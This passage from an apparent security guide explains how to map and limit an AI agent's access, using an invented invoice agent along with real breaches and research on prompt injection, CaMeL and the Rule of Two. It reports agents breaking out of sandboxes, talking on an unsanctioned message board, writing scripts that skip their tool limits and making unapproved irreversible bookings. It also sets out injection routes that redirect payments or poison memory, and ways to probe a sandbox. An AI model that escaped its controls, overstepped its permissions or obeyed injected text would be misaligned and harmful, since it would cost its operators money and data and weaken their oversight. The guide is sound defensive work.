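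Finding every agent is hard because employees connect AI tools on their own. Vercel (2026), a web-hosting company, traced a break-in that April to Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one of its employees used. The attacker got into the employee's Google Workspace account through the tool. To look for such tools, a security team can check which outside apps staff have authorised in email and document systems, which API keys are active, and which AI subscriptions appear in expense claims.

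The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't listed. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) also recommends a named owner and a record of who approved the agent. The finance manager is a sensible owner for the invoice agent, because an IT administrator could switch it off just as quickly but probably wouldn't notice an odd payment.

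People tend to list tools only by the name of the service. OpenAI warns that a company that has approved a familiar service hasn't approved everything the service can do. For instance, a connection for reading email may also permit deleting messages and setting up forwarding rules. An update can add a write action to a tool that could previously only read, so the list should include the tool's version.

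Agents can also communicate through routes that nobody designed for that. In the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to an investigation that Goli cites. The map should therefore include any shared folder, ticket queue or database that more than one agent can use, as well as the official connections between agents.

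### The invoice agent's map

This is the invented wholesaler's map, based on what the reviewer found in the live systems:

| Tool | What the connection allows | Identity and credential | Who stores it, and for how long | What the job needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the accounts mailbox | Read, delete and forward mail in the accounts mailbox and the finance manager's own mailbox | The finance manager's login token | Vendor, until someone revokes it | Read the accounts mailbox |
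| Search contracts and orders | Search and download every contract, including staff contracts | The contract-search server's account | Vendor, one year | Search supplier contracts and orders |
| Edit supplier records | Create, edit, delete and export any supplier record | The agent's account in the accounting system | Vendor, 90 days | Create and edit records |
| Create payments | Pay any supplier on file; the payment service holds payments above €10,000 for a person | The agent's account in the payment service | Vendor, one hour | Create payments |
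| Send email | Write to any address in the finance manager's name | The finance manager's login token | Vendor, until someone revokes it | Write to suppliers and colleagues from the accounts address |
| Run Python | Run any program, read the accounting key and connect to the internet | None of its own | Not applicable | Read invoice files and do calculations |

The agent also keeps notes about suppliers in the vendor's database for 12 months. It calls no other agents.

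The vendor's diagram showed an agent that read one mailbox. But during installation, an engineer connected the email by logging in as the finance manager, because that was quickest. The diagram also left out the accounting key, which the vendor had put where the Python code could read it.

### Stored tokens and the Salesloft Drift breach

The vendor stores all these credentials, so someone who breaks into its systems may be able to use them. Something similar happened in August 2025 to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft.

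Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for these connections, which are credentials that let one program into an account in another without a password. Salesloft said attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*.

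From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (The Hacker News, 2025, *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*).

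One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. It had used Drift to let website visitors contact it. An attacker logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying it. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. Salesloft had revoked the Drift connections by 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't learn that it was affected until 23 August.

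SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that customers who enabled Drift had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, though most probably thought of Drift as just another approved app. The attackers didn't need to trick the chat agent or find a flaw in Salesforce. Someone who steals a token can use it without going through the agent, so the agent's instructions and any approval screen in the harness offer no protection.

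Tokens with narrow access limited some of the damage. The attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email integration, but Larsen and colleagues say these gave access only to the Google Workspace accounts that customers had specifically connected. Cloudflare recommends giving each outside application the least access it needs, never letting a vendor use an administrator's account, and restricting the internet addresses a connection can come from.

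The wholesaler can apply the same advice by having its accounting and payment systems accept the agent's credentials only from the vendor's addresses. It should also practise revoking each credential without waiting for the vendor. OpenAI notes that stopping an agent's task might not invalidate a token it has already received, so the wholesaler should try the old token at the end of the practice run.

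### Borrowed permissions and the confused deputy

An agent can borrow a person's permissions or have its own identity. The advantage of borrowing is that the agent can't open anything the person can't. Borrowing can work well for an assistant that serves one employee and only reads.

But a person's access covers their whole job. In the invented example, the finance manager approves payments above €10,000 by clicking a link that the payment service emails, with no further login. An agent with the finance manager's token can read the email, and its Python code can open the link, so it could approve its own payments. The records would show that the finance manager had approved them. Goli says more generally that borrowed tokens and shared accounts make it difficult to work out who did what.

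The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates. Administrators can then see in the logs which actions the agent took, and can cut off its access without locking out an employee.

Giving an agent a separate identity doesn't stop someone with few privileges from using it as a confused deputy, which means getting it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. It can even make the problem worse, because an agent that serves many people tends to need all of their access. The agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it and nobody checks whether the insider is allowed to delete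 them.

The procurement scenario, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool and ends up approving payments, has the same flaw. The organisation gave the procurement agent broad access to reduce friction, and checked its permissions only when it was first deployed. Other agents then came to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. An access map could have shown that a low-risk tool had a route to payment approval, and reviewing the map a few months later could have shown which other agents now depended on the procurement agent.

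One remedy is for the agent to prove what it is and whom it is acting for. OpenAI describes a token for each task, tied to the agent and to the user or system that started the work. The agent exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that covers a particular resource and action. The system receiving the request can then refuse, for example, to delete firewall logs for someone who isn't allowed to delete them themselves.

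This only partly solves the wholesaler's problem. Invoices arrive by email, often from outside the company, so there may be no employee whose permissions could limit what the agent does. The wholesaler has to set limits for the task itself, for example by using a credential that can pay only the invoiced amount to the supplier named on the invoice being processed.

### Granted, used and needed permissions

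Granted permissions are everything the agent's credentials allow, used permissions are those that appear in the logs, and needed permissions are those the job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of excessive permissions: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

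Suppose the invoice agent's account in the accounting system permits 31 kinds of action. Logs for the past 90 days show that the agent used nine. The reviewer goes through these with the accounts staff, who say the job needs seven of them. The other two were exporting the full supplier list and deleting what the agent took to be duplicate suppliers, and nobody wanted it to do either. The staff add one action that isn't in the logs because it happens only at year end.

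The wholesaler should therefore keep eight permissions and remove 23. If it had removed every permission the agent hadn't used, it would have kept the export and delete permissions, and the agent would have failed at year end. Logs are a good starting point, but someone who knows the work has to make the final list.

Permissions can also last too long. The agencies recommend replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete. They also warn about systems that check permissions only when an agent starts. In another of their scenarios, an attacker compromises a scheduling component connected to a customer-support agent. The agent relies on stored authorisation decisions, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a new check each time. To test for this, the reviewer can remove a permission while the agent is running and have it try the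 action again. The action should fail immediately.

### Checking the map against the live system

A vendor's diagram shows how someone intended the product to work, possibly a year ago. The reviewer can check the map in four ways:

- **Export the permissions from the systems that enforce them.** The wholesaler's administrators can do this for the mail, accounting and payment systems. The vendor's settings page shows only what the vendor's software believes it has.
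- **Ask the running software for its tools.** An MCP server can return a list of every tool it offers, which may be longer than the list in the manual.
- **Compare two sets of logs.** The harness records the tool calls it made, and the target systems record the requests they received. The totals should agree, once the reviewer allows for tools that make several requests per call.
- **Try what the map rules out.** If the agent supposedly can't read staff contracts, the reviewer asks it to fetch one. The reviewer then repeats the attempt using the credential directly, as a thief would.

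In the example, the harness log for one month records 2,300 requests to the accounting system, but the accounting system's own log shows 2,700 from the agent's account. The other 400 came from Python scripts the agent had written to look up suppliers more quickly, using the accounting key it had found. The scripts weren't malicious, but their requests bypassed every restriction built into the "edit supplier records" tool.

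The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and it would be sensible to check this before relying on any log. Goli also wants evidence of the permissions in force at the time of each action, because a least-privilege policy doesn't prove that the agent had least privilege on the day of an incident. A dated export of the permissions after every change would provide much of this evidence.

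### When the agent can run code

The "Run Python" tool in the map can let an agent bypass the limits on its other tools. Those tools each offer a limited set of actions, while a program can do anything that its machine, network and credentials allow. If the wholesaler removes "delete supplier" from the editing tool but the accounting key still permits deletion, a few lines of Python can delete a supplier. A shell, which runs typed commands, creates the same problem. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted outbound network access can bypass higher-level controls.

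The reviewer therefore has to examine the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the code is supposed to run. With the vendor's agreement, the reviewer has the agent run a harmless script that tries to:

- read files from another invoice or another customer's test account
- find credentials in settings, files or the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that can issue credentials to programs on a rented server
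- connect directly to the accounting system and the payment service
- send a short message to an outside server that the reviewer controls, both over an ordinary web connection and hidden in a domain-name lookup, which firewalls often let through
- leave behind a file that the next task can open

Every attempt should fail and appear in a log. If one succeeds, the reviewer adds whatever it reached to the map.

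A sandbox described as having no internet access may still connect to something that does. OpenAI reported that in the July 2026 incident, its agents exploited vulnerabilities in Artifactory, an internal service for managing software packages, to get internet access they weren't meant to have. The map should list every service the sandbox can reach, including routine ones such as package stores and log collectors.

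Monitoring outbound traffic can help when the sandbox fails. Goli describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which monitoring detected unusual data leaving through Tor, a network that can hide where traffic comes from. The team contained the incident within an hour. An attacker took Cloudflare's support cases in about three minutes, so even a response that quick can come too late.

The invoice agent's code only has to read a file and return a result, so the vendor could run it with no network connection and no credentials, and delete the environment after each invoice. This setup is much easier to check than a list of permitted connections. If the vendor can't provide it, the reviewer should either ask for a version without Python or assume that the agent can do anything allowed by any credential the code can reach.

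### Estimating the possible harm

OpenAI uses three terms that can help a reviewer turn the map into an estimate of harm. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, what it can do with them and where it can send things. The effective blast radius is the harm that enforced controls would still allow. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can cause before the next decision it doesn't control.

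The table applies them to the invoice agent as the reviewer found it and again after two repairs. The vendor replaces the finance manager's token with an account that can use only the accounts mailbox, and moves Python into a sandbox without network access or credentials.

| | As found | After the two repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Two mailboxes, all contracts, all supplier records, the payment service, any email address and any internet address | One mailbox, all contracts, all supplier records, the payment service and any email address |
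| Effective blast radius | Theft of any of this data, and fraudulent payments of any size | Theft of data by email, and fraudulent payments of up to €10,000 each |
| Maximum completed effect | Emptying the company's bank account | €2 million a day in payments |

These estimates count only limits that the target systems enforce. The vendor's harness requests approval before the agent changes a supplier's bank details, but the accounting system would accept the change without approval, so a thief with the agent's credential could skip that step.

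The agent can pay out up to €2 million a day without approval. The payment service holds anything above €10,000, but nobody has to approve payments of €10,000 or less, and the service accepts up to 200 payments a day from the agent's account (200 × €10,000 = €2 million), so a limit on each payment does little unless there is also a limit on the total.

The wholesaler makes about 90 of these smaller payments each working day. If they average €1,200, they total €108,000 on a normal day. The payment service could hold any payments beyond a daily total of €150,000 for a person to review. This would cut the maximum amount that could be paid out without review by more than 90%, and would rarely delay a payment outside the month-end rush.

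Payments are also easier to count than leaks. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply stops the agent from sending one alone, but the agent has still read the sensitive records and might be able to disclose them another way. The repaired invoice agent can still email every contract to a stranger, and the wholesaler couldn't get them back. To reduce that risk, the wholesaler would have to restrict which contracts the agent can read or which addresses it can email.

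### Tools that draw the map automatically

Building a map by hand is manageable for six tools but slow for a company with 50 agents. Researchers have started to automate parts of the work.

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads an agent's source code without running it. The program draws a graph of the agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules in the code, with lines showing which parts can call or pass data to others. It can then search the graph for risky routes from a prompt to a powerful tool, such as one that sends messages or runs commands.

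They ran it on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub and found such routes in 238 of them, or 4.4%. The median project took about 14 seconds. The researchers checked 100 of its reports by hand and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 wrong reports, the route existed but the tool at the end was less dangerous than the program reported (it might only read from a database, for example). A reviewer building an access map would probably still want to know about those routes, because reading can lead to a leak.

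The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow hadn't reported, and found nine missed risks. In these cases, developers had often written their own code for running commands or attached tools at runtime. The 9% rate applies to unreported agents with powerful tools, and is not the share of all risks that AgentFlow misses. If the projects contained 2,000 such agents, the same rate would mean about 180 missed risks. An empty report is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

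AgentFlow works only with Python code written in one of five common agent frameworks, and it needs the source code, which the wholesaler doesn't have. The vendor could run AgentFlow and share the graph, but the graph has no category for credentials. It would show that the invoice agent can send email, but not that the agent does so as the finance manager.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a structured file in which someone declares an agent's tools, permissions, credentials, memory, approval rules and logging. A program can then score the file and compare it with earlier versions. Many of the file's fields could serve as columns in an access map. A field can also be marked as unknown, which is better than leaving it blank.

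They filled in the file for 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to the declarations, such as adding a tool or switching off logging. The program found and correctly classified all 33. This was an easy test because the program only had to compare two structured files, but the comparison is useful whenever a vendor releases an update. They also report that the format reveals 100% of the risk categories in their 52 test scenarios, against 20.9% for an ordinary AI inventory. A high score was to be expected, since they designed both the format and the test.

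The risk scores are less dependable. When Dutta and Moharir scored the agents with a second formula, the two rankings were fairly similar (a correlation of 0.73), but only 46% of the agents got the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", from both formulas. A company with 50 agents could reasonably use the scores to decide which to review first, but shouldn't approve an agent because its label is "Moderate".

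AgentRiskBOM also depends on accurate declarations. If the invoice agent's vendor had filled in the file from its own diagram, it would have listed one mailbox and a Python tool with no credentials. The program would have accepted both entries, and the reviewer would still have needed the exported permissions and the 400 unexplained requests to show that the entries were wrong.

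## How to trace paths from untrusted content to harmful actions

After its two repairs, the invented invoice agent has no tool that looks dangerous by itself. It reads the accounts mailbox, updates supplier records and pays suppliers, as the wholesaler intended. But anyone can write to that mailbox, so a stranger's text may influence a payment. As Chu explains, harm can come from a combination of actions that are each authorised, and a defence on one component can't detect an attack that goes through another. An access map lists each tool separately, so the reviewer still has to work out how they connect.

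### From access map to graph

A whiteboard is enough for six tools:

1. Draw a box for every tool, data store and agent, and one for the agent's memory.
2. Mark the boxes whose contents outsiders can write.
3. Mark sensitive data and consequential actions, such as payments.
4. Draw an arrow wherever text or a command can pass from one box to another.
5. Follow every route from outsiders' text to sensitive data or a consequential action. Beside each arrow, write down any control that could stop an attack and the system that enforces it.

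People tend to mark too few boxes in the second step. The wholesaler's mailbox is obvious, but the contracts count too, because suppliers draft many of them. So do the agent's notes, because the agent writes them after reading invoices. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which instructions hidden in a document or website got into the app's saved memories and made it keep sending the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. The wholesaler's graph therefore has an arrow from the invoice to the notes and another from the notes back to the agent, which may read them months later.

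AgentFlow, the program by Wang and colleagues that draws such graphs from source code, reports a route only when text from the prompt can reach the agent, the agent can call the tool, and the agent's text can end up in the details of that call. A reviewer can check the same three conditions by hand. A tool that always sends the same report to the same address doesn't meet the third condition, so it's a low priority.

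AgentFlow found 4,357 paths from untrusted content to harmful actions in 238 risky projects, an average of about 18 each, so blocking one path usually leaves others open. The most common endpoint, found in 129 of the projects, was a tool that sends data outside the system.

### Which combinations to examine

Six tools make 15 pairs and 20 triples. Twenty tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, which is too many to examine one by one. A combination deserves attention if at least one of its tools brings in text that outsiders can write and at least one can change something or send something out.

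In the wholesaler's case, the mailbox and the contract search bring in outsiders' text, while the tools for editing records, creating payments and sending email have effects. The reviewer can leave out Python because it now runs without a network connection or credentials. Before that repair, it would have been the most worrying tool on the list. This leaves 6 pairs and 9 triples. The mailbox is the easiest input for a stranger to reach, so the reviewer starts with the 3 pairs and 6 triples that include it. These are the triples:

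| Tools combined with the mailbox | What hidden text in an invoice might achieve |
|---|---|
| Edit records, create payments | Redirect a supplier's money |
| Search contracts, send email | Leak contracts to a stranger |
| Edit records, send email | Change a supplier's contact address, then send documents to it |
| Create payments, send email | Pay a false invoice and send the finance manager a reassuring message |
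| Search contracts, create payments | Look up an agreed price so that a false invoice matches it |
| Search contracts, edit records | Copy confidential terms into a record that more people can read |

The first two rows come first because the harm they describe is large and hard to undo. The others are worth a few minutes each, and one matters later.

A single tool can contain a dangerous combination of abilities. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public comments, read private code and publish changes, so an attacker needed no other tool. Small exemptions from approval can also be dangerous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how the coding tool Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data out, but exempted a common network-testing command. Together with permission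 to read files, that command could leak secret keys.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for the risk of data theft. An agent fails it if it has all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

If an agent can read private data, take in untrusted content and send data out, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content, and the agent may fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Willison recommends removing one of these three capabilities entirely, because models can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from an attacker's, and there are endless ways to phrase a malicious one. Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but Willison calls this a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying.

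The outbound connection is usually the easiest to remove. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison praises ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in June 2026, for limiting outbound requests with fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. Injected text can still make an answer wrong, but the limits should make it much harder for an attacker to get data out.

Blocking every route by which data can leave is difficult, though. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those messages could leak data when the user opened the emails. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect only to a short list of sites, but one of them would accept files into an attacker's own account. A reviewer should therefore ask who else can receive data at each approved destination.

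The invoice agent fails the test because it can read contracts, receives invoices from strangers, and can send email. Removing the email tool wouldn't fully fix this because a payment reference can also carry a short message to whoever receives the money.

The rule is also too loose for this agent, because hidden text could redirect a payment even if no data could leave. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft. The rule is too strict for some other agents. For example, an agent that reads order numbers and replies "we have received your invoice" has all three capabilities, but an attacker would gain very little from it.

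### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers harmful actions as well as leaks. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

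An agent that needs all three shouldn't operate autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval "or another reliable means of validation". The reasoning is that an attack has to go from hostile input through sensitive access to a harmful effect, so removing any one of these stops it.

Meta gives the example of a hypothetical email assistant. The developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent's configuration can also change during a session. For example, the agent might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

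The invoice agent has all three properties, and none of Meta's options fits it perfectly. Accepting invoices only from known suppliers would keep out most strangers, but not someone who has broken into a supplier's mailbox. Removing access to sensitive systems would prevent the agent from doing its accounts work. The remaining option is supervision, but having a person check every payment would mean about 2,000 checks a month, and the wholesaler may then see little benefit in using an agent.

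The rule is too strict here because it doesn't distinguish between degrees of harm. It treats a €5 payment, a €500,000 payment and a note that a supplier bills in dollars the same way. But its wording also allows "another reliable means of validation". The payment service could check that a payment matches an approved order and goes to an established account, which would be more dependable than a check by a tired clerk.

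The rule can also be too loose. Meta's diagram marked an agent as safe if it processes untrustworthy inputs and can change state but has no sensitive access. Willison welcomed the rule at first, then added a correction saying that such an agent can still do harm. For example, an agent with no private data could read email from strangers and reply from the accounts department's address, telling customers to pay into a new bank account.

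Meta allows an agent to start a new session with an empty context, but the invoice agent keeps its notes for 12 months. The agent could copy text from an invoice into a note in one session, and that note could influence a payment in the next. A reviewer who relies on separate sessions should check what data the agent keeps between them.

Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a compliant design can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Reviewers can use both rules to find agents that need a closer look, but not to estimate how much money is at risk.

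### Following one invoice to the bank

Suppose a stranger emails the wholesaler an invoice containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them, changing an existing supplier's bank details and then paying a series of false invoices to the new account.

Only the vendor's harness requires approval for new bank details, and while tracing the route, the reviewer finds that it doesn't require approval when the agent creates a new supplier. Hidden text could cause the agent to create a supplier and avoid the approval step, so the reviewer leaves that step out of the calculation.

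With only the €10,000 approval threshold, fifty payments of €9,900 would all go through, totalling €495,000 in a day. At the payment service's limit of 200 payments, the most that could be paid out is still the €2 million calculated earlier.

The wholesaler adopts the €150,000 daily cap suggested earlier on everything the agent pays without approval. It adds a second cap of €20,000 a day on such payments to new accounts, meaning those that the payment service has never paid or first paid less than 30 days ago. The payment service enforces both caps. A €20,000 cap on everything the agent pays without approval would limit the day's loss to that amount, but genuine payments total about €108,000 a day and would reach the cap early in the morning.

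| Controls in force | False payments of €9,900 that get through in a day | Most that could reach a new account in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Approval above €10,000 | 200 | €2 million |
| The same, plus the €150,000 daily cap | 15 | €150,000 |
| The same, plus the €20,000 cap on new accounts | 2 | €20,000 |
| The same, and the accounting system holds all new suppliers and bank details for approval | None | €0, unless a person approves a false account |

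The lower cap should rarely delay genuine payments. Each month, the agent changes 40 suppliers' details and adds 10 suppliers. If each of those 50 accounts received two payments averaging €1,200, the payments would total €120,000 a month, or about €6,000 per working day.

A daily cap limits how fast money leaves but not the total. An attacker who took €20,000 on each of 21 working days would have €420,000, so someone has to investigate when the cap holds a payment. A patient attacker could also wait until an account was 30 days old and then take up to €150,000 a day. A dishonest supplier could take as much through its established account, though the wholesaler would know whom to sue. The last row of the table depends on the approver, and choosing which actions a person should review is a separate task.

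The caps don't prevent the agent from leaking contracts. The wholesaler could allow the agent to email only approved addresses, but those addresses have to be in a list that the agent can't change. If the wholesaler used its supplier records, which the agent can edit, hidden text could make the agent change an address and then send the contracts there. This attack uses the combination of mailbox, record editing and email that looked minor in the earlier table.

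A better fix is to limit the contract search to the supplier whose invoice the agent is processing. The route stays open, but it can leak only that supplier's contracts instead of all of them, as long as the agent can't switch the search to another supplier.

OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, payment systems should enforce thresholds, and network controls should stop data from reaching unapproved destinations. The wholesaler's caps follow this advice, and they work whether a harmful action is caused by hidden text, a stolen credential or a serious model error.

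### Separating reading from acting

Caps limit the damage after an attack has influenced the agent. Other designs, such as the Dual LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, are meant to keep outsiders' text from influencing the agent's actions. In that pattern, a privileged model receives only trusted instructions and selects the actions, while a quarantined model with no tools processes the untrusted content.

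Google DeepMind developed this into a system called CaMeL. Willison described it as a promising change after two and a half years of little progress on prompt injection. For an invoice, it would work roughly like this:

1. The privileged model receives the finance team's instructions and writes a short program. The program reads the invoice, extracts the supplier, amount and order number, finds the order and, if everything matches, pays the account on file.
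2. The quarantined model reads the invoice and fills in the values.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It tags every value with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a security policy.

Hidden text can't add a step to the program because it never reaches the privileged model. It could still corrupt a value, such as an account number. With the tags, the wholesaler could forbid the agent to put any account number that came from an email into a supplier's record. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a similar example, in which CaMeL blocks a message after an attacker alters the recipient's address.

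The policy matters because outsiders' data can still determine which of the program's existing steps run. If the program includes "update the supplier's bank details when the invoice shows new ones", an attacker can use a false invoice with a new account number and no hidden instructions, a fraud that has long worked on human clerks.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent searched a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. CaMeL protected each agent separately. The coordinator never obeyed a malicious instruction in the database, but it copied the instruction into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and sent job applicants' details to an outside address.

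Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested it with five models and 949 attack attempts per model in each set-up:

| Set-up | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL on each agent also lowered the share of tasks completed, by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a separate set of 112 professional tasks. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the corresponding drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. A wholesaler might accept this if failed invoices go to a clerk, but not if they sit unnoticed in a queue. The researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies, so the results don't show how well a policy would catch a false account number.

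CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where it can go. Another system, Fides, labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reviews eleven real attacks on agents and finds that all involved a flow of information that the system should have prevented.

Labels are difficult to use with language models because a model mixes everything it reads. The safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of all its inputs, so before long every piece of data has every label and the labels are useless. Once the invoice agent has read an invoice, even a correct payment request would count as untrusted. The system therefore needs controlled exceptions, such as accepting an amount from an invoice once it matches an order that the wholesaler's staff have already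 approved.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a less restrictive design, in which the agent that reads untrusted content can still use tools, but the system limits its calls afterwards. Whatever the vendor calls its design, the reviewer can ask which component sees the text of an invoice and which tools that component can call afterwards. If one model sees the text and can then call all six tools, the vendor hasn't separated reading untrusted content from using tools.

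### How often attacks succeed now

Vendors can now point to tests in which no attack succeeded. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested coding agents in 72 prompt-injection scenarios, running each one ten times. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, an automated check reviews the agent's proposed actions, so the user isn't asked to. OpenAI's competing product, Codex, has an equivalent mode called Auto-review.

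| Models and mode | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

These results are impressive for Anthropic's models, but they provide little evidence of how well auto mode works. The models resisted nearly every attack without it, so the check had almost no attacks to catch.

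Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, which makes the test more credible. But the attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the models in the table. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. The scenarios involved coding agents, so a buyer of an invoice agent can't assume the same rate even if the product uses one of these models.

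Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% if the attempts were independent (the usual 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). Ten runs of the same scenario aren't fully independent, so the upper limit for new kinds of attack is higher. At a success rate of 0.4%, someone who sent the invoice agent 500 malicious emails would have about an 87% chance that at least one worked.

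Attackers who adapt succeed much more often than tests with a fixed set of attacks suggest. Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers repeatedly adjusted their attacks on 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. A group of 500 human participants defeated all 12.

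GPT-5.5 shows the same contrast in a single model. None of the 949 attacks by Peters-Gill and colleagues succeeded against it, even without CaMeL, but *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that OpenAI's own automated attacker consistently got past the model's defences. When a vendor quotes a low attack success rate, the reviewer should ask whether the attackers could see which attempts failed and try again.

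Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for an attack on auto mode. According to a later correction, the attack exploited the agent's environment and wasn't classic prompt injection.

Stronger models probably make a successful attack on the invoice agent less likely. The wholesaler should still set its caps as if an attack will succeed, because it can't measure the remaining risk well and the caps have little downside.

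### Testing a path safely

A reviewer can test these routes without endangering real money or data. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a test for coding agents, is a good example to follow. It runs the agent in an isolated container with no outbound connections and plants canaries, which are fake secrets that show whether the agent touched them. In one version, 35 of the 45 cases contained injected instructions and the other 10 were harmless, so the test could also reveal false alarms.

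For the invoice agent, the vendor and the wholesaler agree on the test in writing and set up a copy of the system. The copy contains invented suppliers and contracts, and its payment service can't move money. All outgoing email goes to a mailbox the reviewer controls. The test has two parts.

In the first part, the reviewer tests whether invoice text can influence the agent's actions by putting harmless instructions, such as a request to add a particular word to a supplier's record, into invoices. The reviewer runs each case several times because results vary, and includes unaltered invoices to see whether the defences disrupt normal work.

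The second part assumes that an attack has already worked. The reviewer makes the harmful requests directly, using the agent's test credentials, and checks whether the payment service and accounting system stop them. This part is more informative because the result doesn't depend on how clever the reviewer's hidden instructions were. These requests would test the €20,000 cap:

- Send three payments of €9,900 to a new account. The service should release two and hold the third.
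- Send the same three payments at the same moment. A badly built cap may check each one before it has counted the others.
- Send two payments just before midnight and two just after. If the cap resets at midnight, €39,600 can leave within minutes, so the cap should cover any 24-hour period.
- Split the payments between two new accounts. The cap should apply to their combined total.

The reviewer checks the results in the payment service's own records and repeats the test for the email route, using a canary contract. Afterwards, the vendor revokes the test credentials and deletes the test copy, including the agent's notes. Otherwise, an instruction planted for the test could still be in the agent's memory when the next real invoice arrives.

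## How to decide which actions need a person's approval

The invented wholesaler's caps limit how much money the invoice agent can lose in a day, but a person still has to judge whether a supplier's new bank account is genuine. If people had to judge everything else too, the wholesaler would be paying for both an agent and someone to watch it, so it needs a way to choose which actions require approval.

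### Five questions about each action

The reviewer goes through the access map and asks these questions about every action that could do noticeable harm:

1. Can anyone undo it?
2. What does it cost if it's wrong?
3. Does it leave the organisation?
4. Could a rule or a cap stop it instead?
5. Could a person judge it from what the approval screen shows?

Whether someone can undo an action depends on who notices and how soon. In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and couldn't undo this. The gym's staff could presumably have put the customer back, but only if they found out before the class.

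An estimate of the harm an action could do should include any harm it makes possible later. Changing a supplier's account number to an incorrect one loses no money that day, but every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account.

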